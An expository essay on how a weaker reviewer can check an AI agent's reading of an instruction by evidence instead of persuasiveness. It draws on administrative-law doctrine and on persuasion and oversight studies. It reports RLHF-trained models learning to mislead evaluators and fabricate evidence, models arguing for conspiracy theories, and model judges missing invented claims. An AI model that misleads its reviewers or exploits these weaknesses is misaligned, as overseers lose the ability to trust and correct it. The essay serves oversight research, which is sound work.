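# Judging an AI's reading of an instruction by checkable evidence instead of persuasiveness

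## What is being reviewed, and what would make a reading correct

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as sending messages, editing files or changing database records. People mostly instruct them in ordinary language, which leaves room for different readings, so an agent has to decide what an instruction asks for before acting on it. If someone checks its work, the agent may also have to defend its reading. Checking is then difficult, because the agent may be better at arguing than the person checking and can defend a wrong reading as easily as a right one.

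The *interpreter* is the AI system that decides what an instruction means and argues for that decision. The *principal* is the person or body whose instruction it is. The *reviewer*, a person or a weaker model, must accept or reject the interpreter's *reading*, which is a statement of what the instruction requires, permits or forbids in a given case. An argument's *persuasiveness* is how likely it is to make the reviewer accept its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. *Checkable evidence* is evidence the reviewer can test by a procedure whose result does not depend on how well the interpreter argues.

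### One instruction, three readings

Suppose a manager at a company that sells online subscriptions writes to an AI agent, "Clear out the inactive customer accounts before Friday's audit." The agent reads this as an order to permanently delete every account without a login for twelve months. Because the deletion can't be undone, the company requires one of the manager's colleagues to approve it first. The manager is the principal, the agent is the interpreter, and the colleague is the reviewer.

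The agent sends the colleague a short defence of its reading. It argues that "clear out" ordinarily means to remove entirely, and that the company's data policy treats twelve months without a login as inactivity. It adds that last year's clean-up before the audit was done by deletion, and that auditors object when a company keeps personal data it no longer uses. The defence sounds sensible, but the colleague can think of two other readings. The manager may want the agent to archive the accounts, moving them out of the live system with their records intact, or to remove only the accounts that customers have closed.

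Real systems face the same kind of choice. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put the language model GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and bound it by Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The model learned from an earlier passenger that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, it decided to lock them inside for their own safety. Later, when told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good. The model made both decisions under the same laws but changed its view of what they required.

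### Three standards of correctness

Whether the deletion reading is correct depends on what "correct" means, and there are at least three candidates.

One standard is *ordinary meaning*, under which a reading is correct if it matches what ordinary readers would take the words to say. The agent does fairly well by this standard. "Clear out" suggests that the accounts should be removed, and "inactive" suggests disuse more than closure. The twelve-month cut-off has less support, since nothing in the manager's sentence supplies one. The relevant evidence is about usage, such as dictionaries or the answers of a sample of readers.

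Agreement among several models would be easier to obtain than such a sample, but it measures consistency, not truth. He et al. tested two remedies for ambiguous rules, rewriting the rules and prescribing a method of interpretation, on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both made the verdicts of a panel of models more uniform, which is useful, but a whole panel could agree that "inactive" means "unused" and still be wrong about what this manager wanted.

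The second standard is the *principal's meaning*, which is what the manager wanted. Suppose the company's customer database has a status field in which "inactive" marks accounts that customers have closed, and the manager had that field on her screen when she wrote the instruction. Then she meant the closed accounts, and much of the agent's deletion list falls outside her request. A survey of strangers would hardly help show what she meant. The colleague would do better to check the status field and the manager's earlier messages, or ask her.

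Now suppose the auditors plan to inspect a sample of closed accounts and the manager does not know it. She did mean removal, but if she had known about the inspection, she would have wanted the records kept intact and out of the way. Under the third standard, *endorsement on reflection*, a reading is correct if the principal would approve of it once she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Here that favours archiving. The evidence is partly about the world (what the auditors will ask for, what the company loses if the records are gone) and partly about the manager (how she responds when someone tells her about the inspection).

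This last standard is the hardest to apply because it concerns a reaction that may never take place and that may depend on which facts she hears and who selects them. It also lets the interpreter overrule people for their own good. He and colleagues see that danger in one principle developers have used in training, which is to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run." They think a model could take it to permit paternalistic action that harms individual users in the short term.

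On these suppositions, each standard picks out a different reading of a nine-word sentence, and evidence that is strong under one standard can be nearly worthless under another. A skilled arguer can exploit this by switching standards partway through. The agent can start with the dictionary, turn to the manager's presumed intentions where the dictionary doesn't settle the meaning, and finish with what she would surely want if she understood data protection. Each step may be reasonable even though no single standard supports the whole argument. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing the standard first and then checking whether each piece of evidence bears on it.

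Somebody has to choose which standard to fix. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, treat the method of interpretation as a design decision. Their options include textualism, which stays close to the words, and intentionalism, which looks for what the author meant. These correspond roughly to the first two standards. Purposivism, which reads a rule in light of its aims, is close to the third but not the same. For an office instruction, the principal's meaning seems the natural default, because the manager can be consulted and nobody else has planned around her wording. Ordinary meaning has a stronger case for a published rule, because many people rely on it.

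Often the agent should just ask the manager what the instruction meant. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification. But asking can't always replace reviewing the agent's reading. An AI agent may handle a great many instructions a day, the manager may be out of reach until Friday, and some principals are committees or legislatures with no single mind to question. The interpreter also words the question, and a busy manager who is still thinking of the closed accounts may say yes to "Shall I clear the accounts nobody has used for a year?"

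### How courts weigh an agency's reading

American courts have long done a version of the reviewer's job. A government agency administers a statute, interprets it, and defends that interpretation before a judge who usually knows the field less well. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, likens AI models to judges because both extend general rules and past examples to situations that nobody foresaw. But when an AI's reading is under review, the AI looks more like the agency, and the reviewer more like the judge.

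The standard account of how much weight an agency's view should get comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944). Seven employees of a packing plant claimed overtime for the three and a half to four nights a week they had agreed to spend in or near the company's fire hall, where they could sleep or play pool but had to answer alarms. The Administrator, an official who helped enforce the Fair Labor Standards Act, proposed counting all of those hours except the time for sleeping and eating. No statute specified how much weight judges should give his view, and the Court held that it could guide them without binding them. Its weight would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, whether his reasoning was valid, how consistent the view was with his other statements, and whatever else gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

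Forty years later, in *Chevron*, the Court required much more deference. Judges first had to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one they would not have reached themselves. This rule, *Chevron* deference, lasted until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on agencies and their review by courts, requires judges to exercise their own judgement. It also held that every statute has a single best meaning, so any other reading is impermissible. *Skidmore* remains good law, so judges may still seek help from an agency's view. The majority thought such views especially useful when they date from about the time of the statute and have stayed the same since.

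As Justice Kagan predicted in her dissent, judges who used to disagree about what counts as ambiguous now disagree about what "respect" for an agency requires. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) describes a split among the federal appeals courts. A Ninth Circuit panel treated an immigration board's view of which thefts can lead to deportation as "entitled to" *Skidmore* deference, and critics complained that the panel never worked out the best reading for itself. The Fourth Circuit took a similar approach. The Fifth Circuit questioned whether *Skidmore* still has a purpose, since a court should adopt the best reading whether or not the agency supports it.

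Scholars divide along much the same line. McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, accept an "educational" version of the doctrine, in which a judge gives an agency's view only the weight its reasons and sources would carry if anyone else offered them. They reject a "deferential" version, in which the view gains weight because an expert agency holds it, but they concede that most scholars think this version is still good law. Zaic (2026), in *The Skidmore Compromise*, proposes a middle way in which judges adopt the agency's reading only to break a tie they cannot otherwise resolve. The dispute may matter less in practice than the literature suggests, at least in health law. According to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, most courts that cited *Loper Bright* in cases about federal health agencies did so in passing or found that it made no difference.

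### Which factors a reviewer can check

Someone reviewing an AI's reading can apply some of the *Skidmore* factors by checking the record, but others depend on whether the reviewer finds the reading convincing.

Consistency with earlier statements is the clearest example of checkable evidence. When the Fifth Circuit considered a Labor Department rule on overtime, it could note that the department had issued minimum salary rules for decades and had always claimed the power to do so, as Bloomberg Law reports. The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, read a ban on sex discrimination to cover gender identity in 2016, dropped that reading in 2020 and restored it in 2024. A clerk could establish either history from the published rules without weighing any legal arguments. The manager's colleague can similarly look up how the agent handled the manager's earlier requests. If she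 asked it in spring to "clear out" old invoices and it archived them, the agent would need to explain why it now reads the phrase differently.

This kind of check is limited because an interpreter can be consistently wrong, and one that changes its reading may be correcting a mistake. The colleague also has to judge whether invoices and accounts are alike enough to compare, though that takes far less judgement than answering the whole question.

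Thoroughness is only partly checkable. A reviewer can use access logs to check whether the agent opened the audit plan or looked up what "inactive" means in the database. But the Court referred to the thoroughness *evident* in an agency's consideration, and a language model needs only seconds to write ten pages that look thorough. A long and careful bulletin from a government office presumably took somebody real work, so its length was some evidence of thoroughness, whereas the length of an AI's memorandum provides hardly any.

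To credit the validity of reasoning, however, the reviewer has to follow the argument and find it sound, and when the arguer is the stronger party, that judgment needs an independent check. The catch-all about "power to persuade" comes close to making persuasiveness the test.

This does less damage in a courtroom, because the legal model assumes that the judge can assess the argument. The Supreme Court majority made that assumption explicit in *Loper Bright*, holding that courts have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities and agencies do not. It added that judges have help with technical questions from parties and outside contributors who know the subject well. McGinnis and Pillari similarly argue that experts who can educate the heads of an agency can also educate a court. The Fifth Circuit's dilemma, too, rejects deference by assuming that the judge can tell which reading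 is best. If a reviewer cannot tell, the dilemma does not settle how much weight to give the interpreter.

The manager's colleague may have neither of the judge's advantages. The agent has read more of the company's files than the colleague ever will, and no opposing party has argued for archiving. The agent's explanation can certainly mislead a reviewer in that position, since people do accept skilful arguments for wrong answers. Zaic's tiebreaker would not help much, because a weak reviewer will see ties where there are none, or miss real ones after the interpreter argues that one reading is clearly better.

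The agent's stated reasons also don't necessarily reveal how it reached its reading. Kolt and colleagues value the legal duty to give reasons because it partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials decide. But they caution that the available technical methods, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons behind its outputs.

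Four methods try to give such a reviewer evidence that can be checked. In the first, the reviewer splits the reading into *sub-claims*, statements that the reading depends on and that can be tested separately, such as the claim that the data policy defines inactivity as twelve months without a login. In the second, the interpreter predicts something that will become known later, such as what the manager will say when she is shown the deletion list, and the reviewer scores the prediction once she answers. In the third, *cross-examination*, a second model questions the interpreter and looks for contradictions and unsupported claims. In the fourth, the reviewer writes down a *precommitted criterion*, a test that the reading must pass, before seeing the reading or its defence. Courts have similarly expected Congress to use explicit words when it gives an agency a power of great economic and political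 significance.

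## Why being convinced is weak evidence about a stronger arguer

Suppose the manager's colleague reads the agent's defence of deleting the accounts and finds it convincing. How much that should count depends on how often the agent would defend a wrong reading of the instruction just as convincingly, which the colleague can't learn by rereading the defence.

### The likelihood ratio

A standard way to measure the strength of evidence is to ask how probable it would be if a claim were true, and how probable if the claim were false. Here the evidence is the reviewer's own conviction, so the *likelihood ratio* is

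P(convinced | reading right) ÷ P(convinced | reading wrong)

where the upright bar means "given that". By Bayes' rule, the reviewer takes the odds that the reading was right before hearing the defence and multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 10 would be strong evidence, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose 70% of the agent's past readings were right, so the colleague starts with a probability of 0.70. Out of 1,000 such readings, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. If the agent's defences convince the colleague in 95% of the right cases and 50% of the wrong ones, the colleague is convinced 815 times, and the reading is right in 665 of them. Being convinced therefore raises the probability to about 0.82, a useful gain. If a more skilled agent also convinces the colleague in 90% of the wrong cases, the colleague is convinced 935 times, but the reading is still right in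 only 665 of them, or about 0.71. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 1.9 to about 1.06. The colleague may feel equally sure in both situations, but being convinced by the more skilled agent is almost no evidence that the reading is right.

A failed defence is more informative, but it is rare. In the second situation, the agent fails to convince only 65 times in 1,000. Its reading is wrong in 30 of those cases, so an unconvinced colleague's confidence that the reading is right should drop from 0.70 to about 0.54.

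Skill tends to push the ratio towards 1 because neither rate can go above 1. A competent arguer with a right reading already convinces nearly everyone, so more skill mostly raises the success rate of wrong readings. Some skills, such as finding the decisive document or explaining it clearly, probably help right readings more, because more such documents support them. Fluency, confidence and a ready answer to every objection help right and wrong readings about equally. The ratio also depends on how well the reviewer spots errors, since this limits how often wrong readings succeed. The same agent could produce a ratio of 5 with a database administrator and 1.1 with a new hire.

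### A tidy explanation for either answer

*Snell*, an American insurance dispute, depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), the model replied without qualification that such an installation can be part of landscaping, but models given other prompts have given the opposite answer, and both answers came with a tidy explanation.

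If a model can explain "yes" and "no" equally well, the quality of its explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Its choice of answer might still be informative, since a model that usually picks the right reading has probably picked it this time. But that evidence comes from the model's record, which the colleague's starting figure of 0.70 already includes. Raising the figure because the explanation reads well would count the same evidence twice.

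Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead object to the assumption that "landscaping" has one correct meaning. They think it has several legitimate ones, including improving the look of land and maintaining what grows on it. A judge would normally compare the possible meanings and publicly justify choosing one, whereas the model's reply conceals that there was a choice. If they are right, the likelihood ratio is undefined until someone sets a standard of correctness. The manager's instruction is easier in this respect, at least under the principal's-meaning standard, because she presumably wanted something in particular.

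The colleague in the trampoline case can test the agent's defence of deletion by asking it, in a fresh session, for its best defence of archiving the accounts. The agent might reply that "clear out" means removing the accounts from the live system, and that nobody destroys records just before an audit. If this is as convincing as the defence of deletion, then persuasiveness doesn't help the colleague choose between the two readings. A less convincing reply wouldn't show that deletion was the right reading, though, because the agent could have defended archiving badly.

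### What the experiments on persuasion measured

The early evidence concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training procedure in which developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied it to two small models. They then gave people three minutes to judge each of the models' answers to questions about long passages, and ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem. Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct.

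The study also measured how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. After training, this rate rose on the passage questions from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training signal and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The highest possible ratio, which assumes evaluators approved every correct output, therefore fell from about 2.4 to 1.5, from 2.1 to 1.4 and from 3.4 to 2.1 in the three set-ups.

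Nobody had instructed these models to deceive. After training, they defended wrong answers more consistently and fabricated more believable evidence, and their faulty programs passed the few tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem. The models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators were rushed, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

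Since then, researchers have tested much stronger models against people with good reasons to resist or compete with them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring the ratio in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people, some to take a quiz with two options per question and others to act as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders had been told to push, which was right or wrong at random. Some quiz takers faced a human persuader and others the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

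Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.9. For the human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of about 2.4. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, and agreeing with it was weaker evidence of being right. Both ratios partly reflect what the quiz takers already knew, since the rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway.

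The paper separately reports accuracy, which doesn't line up exactly with those rates. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. People got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The simple average of those two figures is about 68.8%, so people did no better with a persuader that was right half the time than with no persuader.

In that quiz the truth still had some advantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar advantage where people had less information to judge by. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false. In the first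 experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy slightly stronger than those against it, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84.

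The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, gave much the same result, as did three of the four newer models in the last experiment. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions were. On average, then, feeling one's belief change in these conversations was a poor guide to whether it was moving towards the truth. Very large changes were a somewhat better guide. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

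Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and barely changed the effect of arguing against the theory. This suggests that much of a wrong case's persuasiveness comes from false statements, which a reviewer could in principle check. They don't account for all of it, because a model can also mislead with true statements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how far AI systems now exceed trained people at persuasion. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight paid hours each, and were competing for bonuses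 of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters came back for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one to the debaters' length and speed, around 50 words every minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups of conversations in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners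 were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't supply a likelihood ratio. They also mostly measured modest shifts that faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't help a colleague who has to approve a deletion before Friday. The finding about volume suggests limiting how much the agent may write in its own defence. A short defence gives the colleague fewer claims to keep track of, but even an agent that argues no better than a champion debater can still defend a wrong reading.

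### Explanations compared with evidence

None of this shows that a reviewer should want less information. An agent's defence usually mixes an explanation of why its answer is right with the evidence for it, and several studies separate the two.

In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdict on each of eight factual claims, along with its stated certainty. Depending on the group, they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict and had to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as most useful, whether or not the AI was right and whatever explanation they saw. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and those who trusted the system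 more relied more on its explanations. Because these findings concern what people relied on, they show how an explanation can take the place of checking, but not whether reading the documents led to better decisions.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined a photo-based assessment with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice, and some saw written explanations. The researchers arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. People still followed the advice more when the assessments visibly agreed. Seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions.

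Explanations also made people follow the advice more, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They did improve overall accuracy. But when advice is right three times in four, anyone who accepts all of it scores 75%, so a person who was scoring lower can improve just by accepting more of it. The same would happen with the agent's readings, 70% of which are right. A company that tracked only how often its reviewers decided correctly could see that figure rise as they stopped catching errors.

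The agreement result also bears on the agent's defence. The agent cites the dictionary sense of "clear out", the data policy, last year's clean-up and the auditors' attitude, all of which point to deletion. Because the agent chose which four to present, their agreement may reflect only that selection, even though they look like independent evidence.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation helps people use AI advice well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Describing the system's reasoning, even in plain terms, isn't enough. For example, a paragraph about the system's general approach to mazes doesn't let people check its solution, but a line drawn through the maze does, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't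 allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like, which would account for the many studies in which explanations failed to help.

Later work mostly fits the thesis. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how people handle false statements from AI advisers in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They report that source citations and noticeable inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want the field to move from after-the-fact explanations to expert tests of a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

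Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it listed its sources, even though they opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The sources in that experiment were good, but in other settings a list of references that nobody opens can be one more thing that makes an answer persuasive.

In the agent's defence, "The data policy defines inactivity as twelve months without a login" passes Fok and Weld's test if the agent gives the page, because the colleague can check it. "Auditors object when a company keeps personal data it no longer uses" fails as it stands, because the agent names no auditor or document. If the colleague finds the definition on the page, that confirms what the policy says, but not whether the manager was using the policy's definition.

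### What a weaker reviewer can still judge

The colleague may still have reason to listen to the defence. Suppose the company wants a probability of at least 0.80 before it approves an irreversible deletion. A colleague who disregards every argument stays at 0.70 and rejects all 1,000 readings, including the 700 that are right. With a likelihood ratio of 1.9, a colleague who listens would approve 665 of the right readings, but also 150 wrong ones. That may or may not be acceptable when deletion can't be undone. At a ratio of 1.06, the colleague never reaches 0.80 and still rejects every reading.

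An argument can also inform reviewers without requiring their trust. When they can see for themselves that each step holds, they are checking the argument, much as one checks a proof. If the agent points out that the manager's sentence mentions an audit, the colleague can confirm this by reading the sentence. In the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, honest argument raised accuracy by 12 points over working alone, a gain that people who ignored it would have missed. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims brought belief below its starting level. Experiments comparing debate with consultancy, where one model argues unopposed, test whether an opposing arguer reliably gives a reviewer this kind of help.

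"Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, considers the harder case, where the listener can't follow the steps. Goldman imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. Many of their statements are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

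On the first, Goldman distinguishes being justified by an argument from being justified by how someone argues. A novice who can't assess the premises might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman thinks this can be reasonable, but he warns against relying on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Language models are a fairly extreme case. They reply to everything immediately and in good prose, so the manner of a reply hardly helps to show whether a model is well informed or only fluent. The colleague is also worse placed than Goldman's novice in one respect, with only one expert to listen to.

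He applies the same reasoning as the likelihood ratio to agreement. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, they are just as likely to agree with him when he is wrong, so their agreement is no further evidence for his claim. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Ten more copies of the agent, given the same files and the same prompt, are almost like the guru's followers, so their agreement adds little. Agreement from a different model that had seen only the manager's earlier messages would be stronger evidence.

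Evidence of bias is also useful for judging an AI agent, with some adjustment. An agent has no consulting fees to disclose, but its developers may have trained it on people's approval. If they did, the experiments by Wen and colleagues give a reason to discount its persuasiveness. Credentials are less useful, because a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that an agent understands what a particular manager means by "inactive".

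Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge past ones, he argues, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can be one that anyone can check later. For example, a novice can't assess an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a given date, but can go outside on that date and look.

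People seem to use this kind of evidence when they get it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers sometimes stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that happened, the rate at which they went along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, whereas the same experience with a human persuader made no real difference. The manager's colleague could do this more deliberately by looking up the agent's earlier readings and counting how many the manager later reversed. A recorded reversal is stronger evidence than the absence of one, because the manager may never have noticed what the agent did.

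## Splitting a reading into claims that can be checked

The colleague can use the agent's record of reversals to decide how far to trust the agent in general. To judge this particular reading, the colleague can look at the claims it depends on. Most readings rest on several plain statements about documents, records and events, and someone who couldn't settle the whole question can often check those one at a time.

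### From a reading to a list

The colleague first writes the reading down, so that it can't change when a check fails. "Delete the inactive accounts" would be too vague. A usable version is "The instruction requires the agent to permanently delete, before Friday, the 2,000 accounts on its list, none of which has had a login in the past twelve months." If the agent later switches to archiving the accounts, or to a shorter list, that is a new reading and needs a new review.

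The colleague then lists what must be true for the reading to be correct, and sorts the list into claims about the text, the records, past usage and consequences. Sorting helps mainly by exposing gaps. In its defence, the agent covered the wording, the data policy and last year's clean-up, but the only consequence it mentioned was that auditors object to stale personal data. It gave no reason to think the company could do without the records.

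| Kind | What must be true | Where the colleague can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The message allows permanent deletion and doesn't limit it to closed accounts | The manager's message |
| Records | The data policy treats twelve months without a login as inactivity | The policy in the company's document store |
| Records | None of the 2,000 accounts has had a login in that time | The server's login log |
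| Past usage | By "inactive" the manager usually means unused | Her earlier messages |
| Past usage | By "clear out" she usually means delete | Last year's clean-up, the invoices in spring |
| Consequences | Nobody will need the records after Friday | The audit plan, the legal department's list of records to keep |

Each test should use a source that the interpreter doesn't control. A spreadsheet of login dates that the agent prepared is part of its argument, and so is a policy paragraph that it pasted into its defence. If the agent can edit the customer database, the last-login field is also suspect, and the colleague should prefer a server log that the agent can't write to.

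Which claims belong on the list depends on the standard of correctness. If the audit plan shows that the auditors will inspect closed accounts, the claim about consequences is false. That rules out the deletion reading if the standard is what the principal would endorse on reflection, but not if it is what the principal meant.

### The residual step

Suppose the colleague applies the principal's-meaning standard, and the claims about the policy and the login log hold. The colleague still has to infer the reading from these claims. This inference is the *residual step*, and the checks don't establish it. It's worth writing down too: "Since the data policy calls these accounts inactive, and last year's clean-up worked by deletion, the manager's instruction requires deleting them." The weak point is then fairly easy to see. Nothing so far shows that the manager was using the policy's definition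 of "inactive" rather than the database's.

To see how much the reading depends on the residual step, the colleague can ask whether each sub-claim would be true even if a rival reading were right. The policy defines inactivity the same way whatever the manager meant, so finding the definition there can't favour deletion over archiving. The login log doesn't distinguish between them either. Failing either check could refute the deletion reading, but passing both doesn't rule out its rivals. The manager's earlier messages are more useful, because if she has regularly written "inactive" for closed accounts, that supports one reading over another.

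*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an automated system with the same gap. Its code compares every quotation with the passage it cites, admits a finding only when a second, independent reading agrees, and derives a verdict from the admitted findings by a fixed rule. The paper calls the output a "certificate" and states that it "is not a proof that the verdict is true". Of 958 certificates, only two reported conflicting evidence, because that verdict requires admitted findings on both sides, which the system rarely produced. The colleague's list could likewise make the evidence look more one-sided than it is if nobody adds the claims that would favour archiving.

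### Judging one step at a time

Even with a good list, people judge each item less reliably than one might hope. Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran an early experiment on *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. In either case, the expert argued for the claim using sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some judges saw one sub-claim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim with its sub-claims. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to hold, and the main claim passed only if every step passed.

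Ought analysed 49 such arguments, with about four steps each. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable settings for combining judgements, which Ought picked after seeing the data, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. In a comparison of three other settings, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe claims, with average estimates mostly above 50% even for false ones. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments this short.

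Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One argument held that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the review stressed the film's politics and expressed excitement that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the conclusion, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation shows that something is missing.

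The residual step fails here, and the agent's case for deletion has the same flaw. The policy's definition and the manager's request are both real, but nothing links them. The experiment suggests letting people object in their own words and explicitly telling whoever judges the residual step to look for what the sub-claims don't cover.

Having a model go through the steps doesn't automatically help. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested model judges on records of agents' work, including some where the experimenters had added one invented sentence to the agent's final reply. In one, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly. It caught one of the four invented sentences in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42. Repeated votes by the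 same judge didn't help, since it mostly missed the same cases each time. The judge was a fairly small model with a single prompt, so a stronger one might do much better. Still, a colleague who uses a model to check a reading shouldn't count three matching verdicts from it as three separate checks.

### Drawing checks at random

To confirm the item on the colleague's list that says none of the 2,000 selected accounts was recently active, the colleague would have to look up every account, and may have time for only a few dozen. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a reviewer can conclude from checking only some of the cases. It draws on *interactive proofs*, a topic in computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover of unlimited ability. Its main example is an organiser checking whether a conference schedule written by a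 language model is free of conflicts, but the procedure also applies to the accounts.

1. Before any discussion, the reviewer writes a complete list of the requirements that the claim implies and fixes the records to check them against. Here there is one requirement per account.
2. The reviewer draws a requirement at random, asks the interpreter for the relevant record, and compares the answer with the original.
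3. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies an *evidence value*, which starts at 1, by 1/q. Here q is an upper bound on the chance that a check passes when the claim is false.
5. The reviewer accepts once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If time runs out first, the reviewer rejects.

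With δ = 0.05, the evidence value has to reach 20. This value measures how surprising so many passes would be if the claim were false, not the probability that the claim is true.

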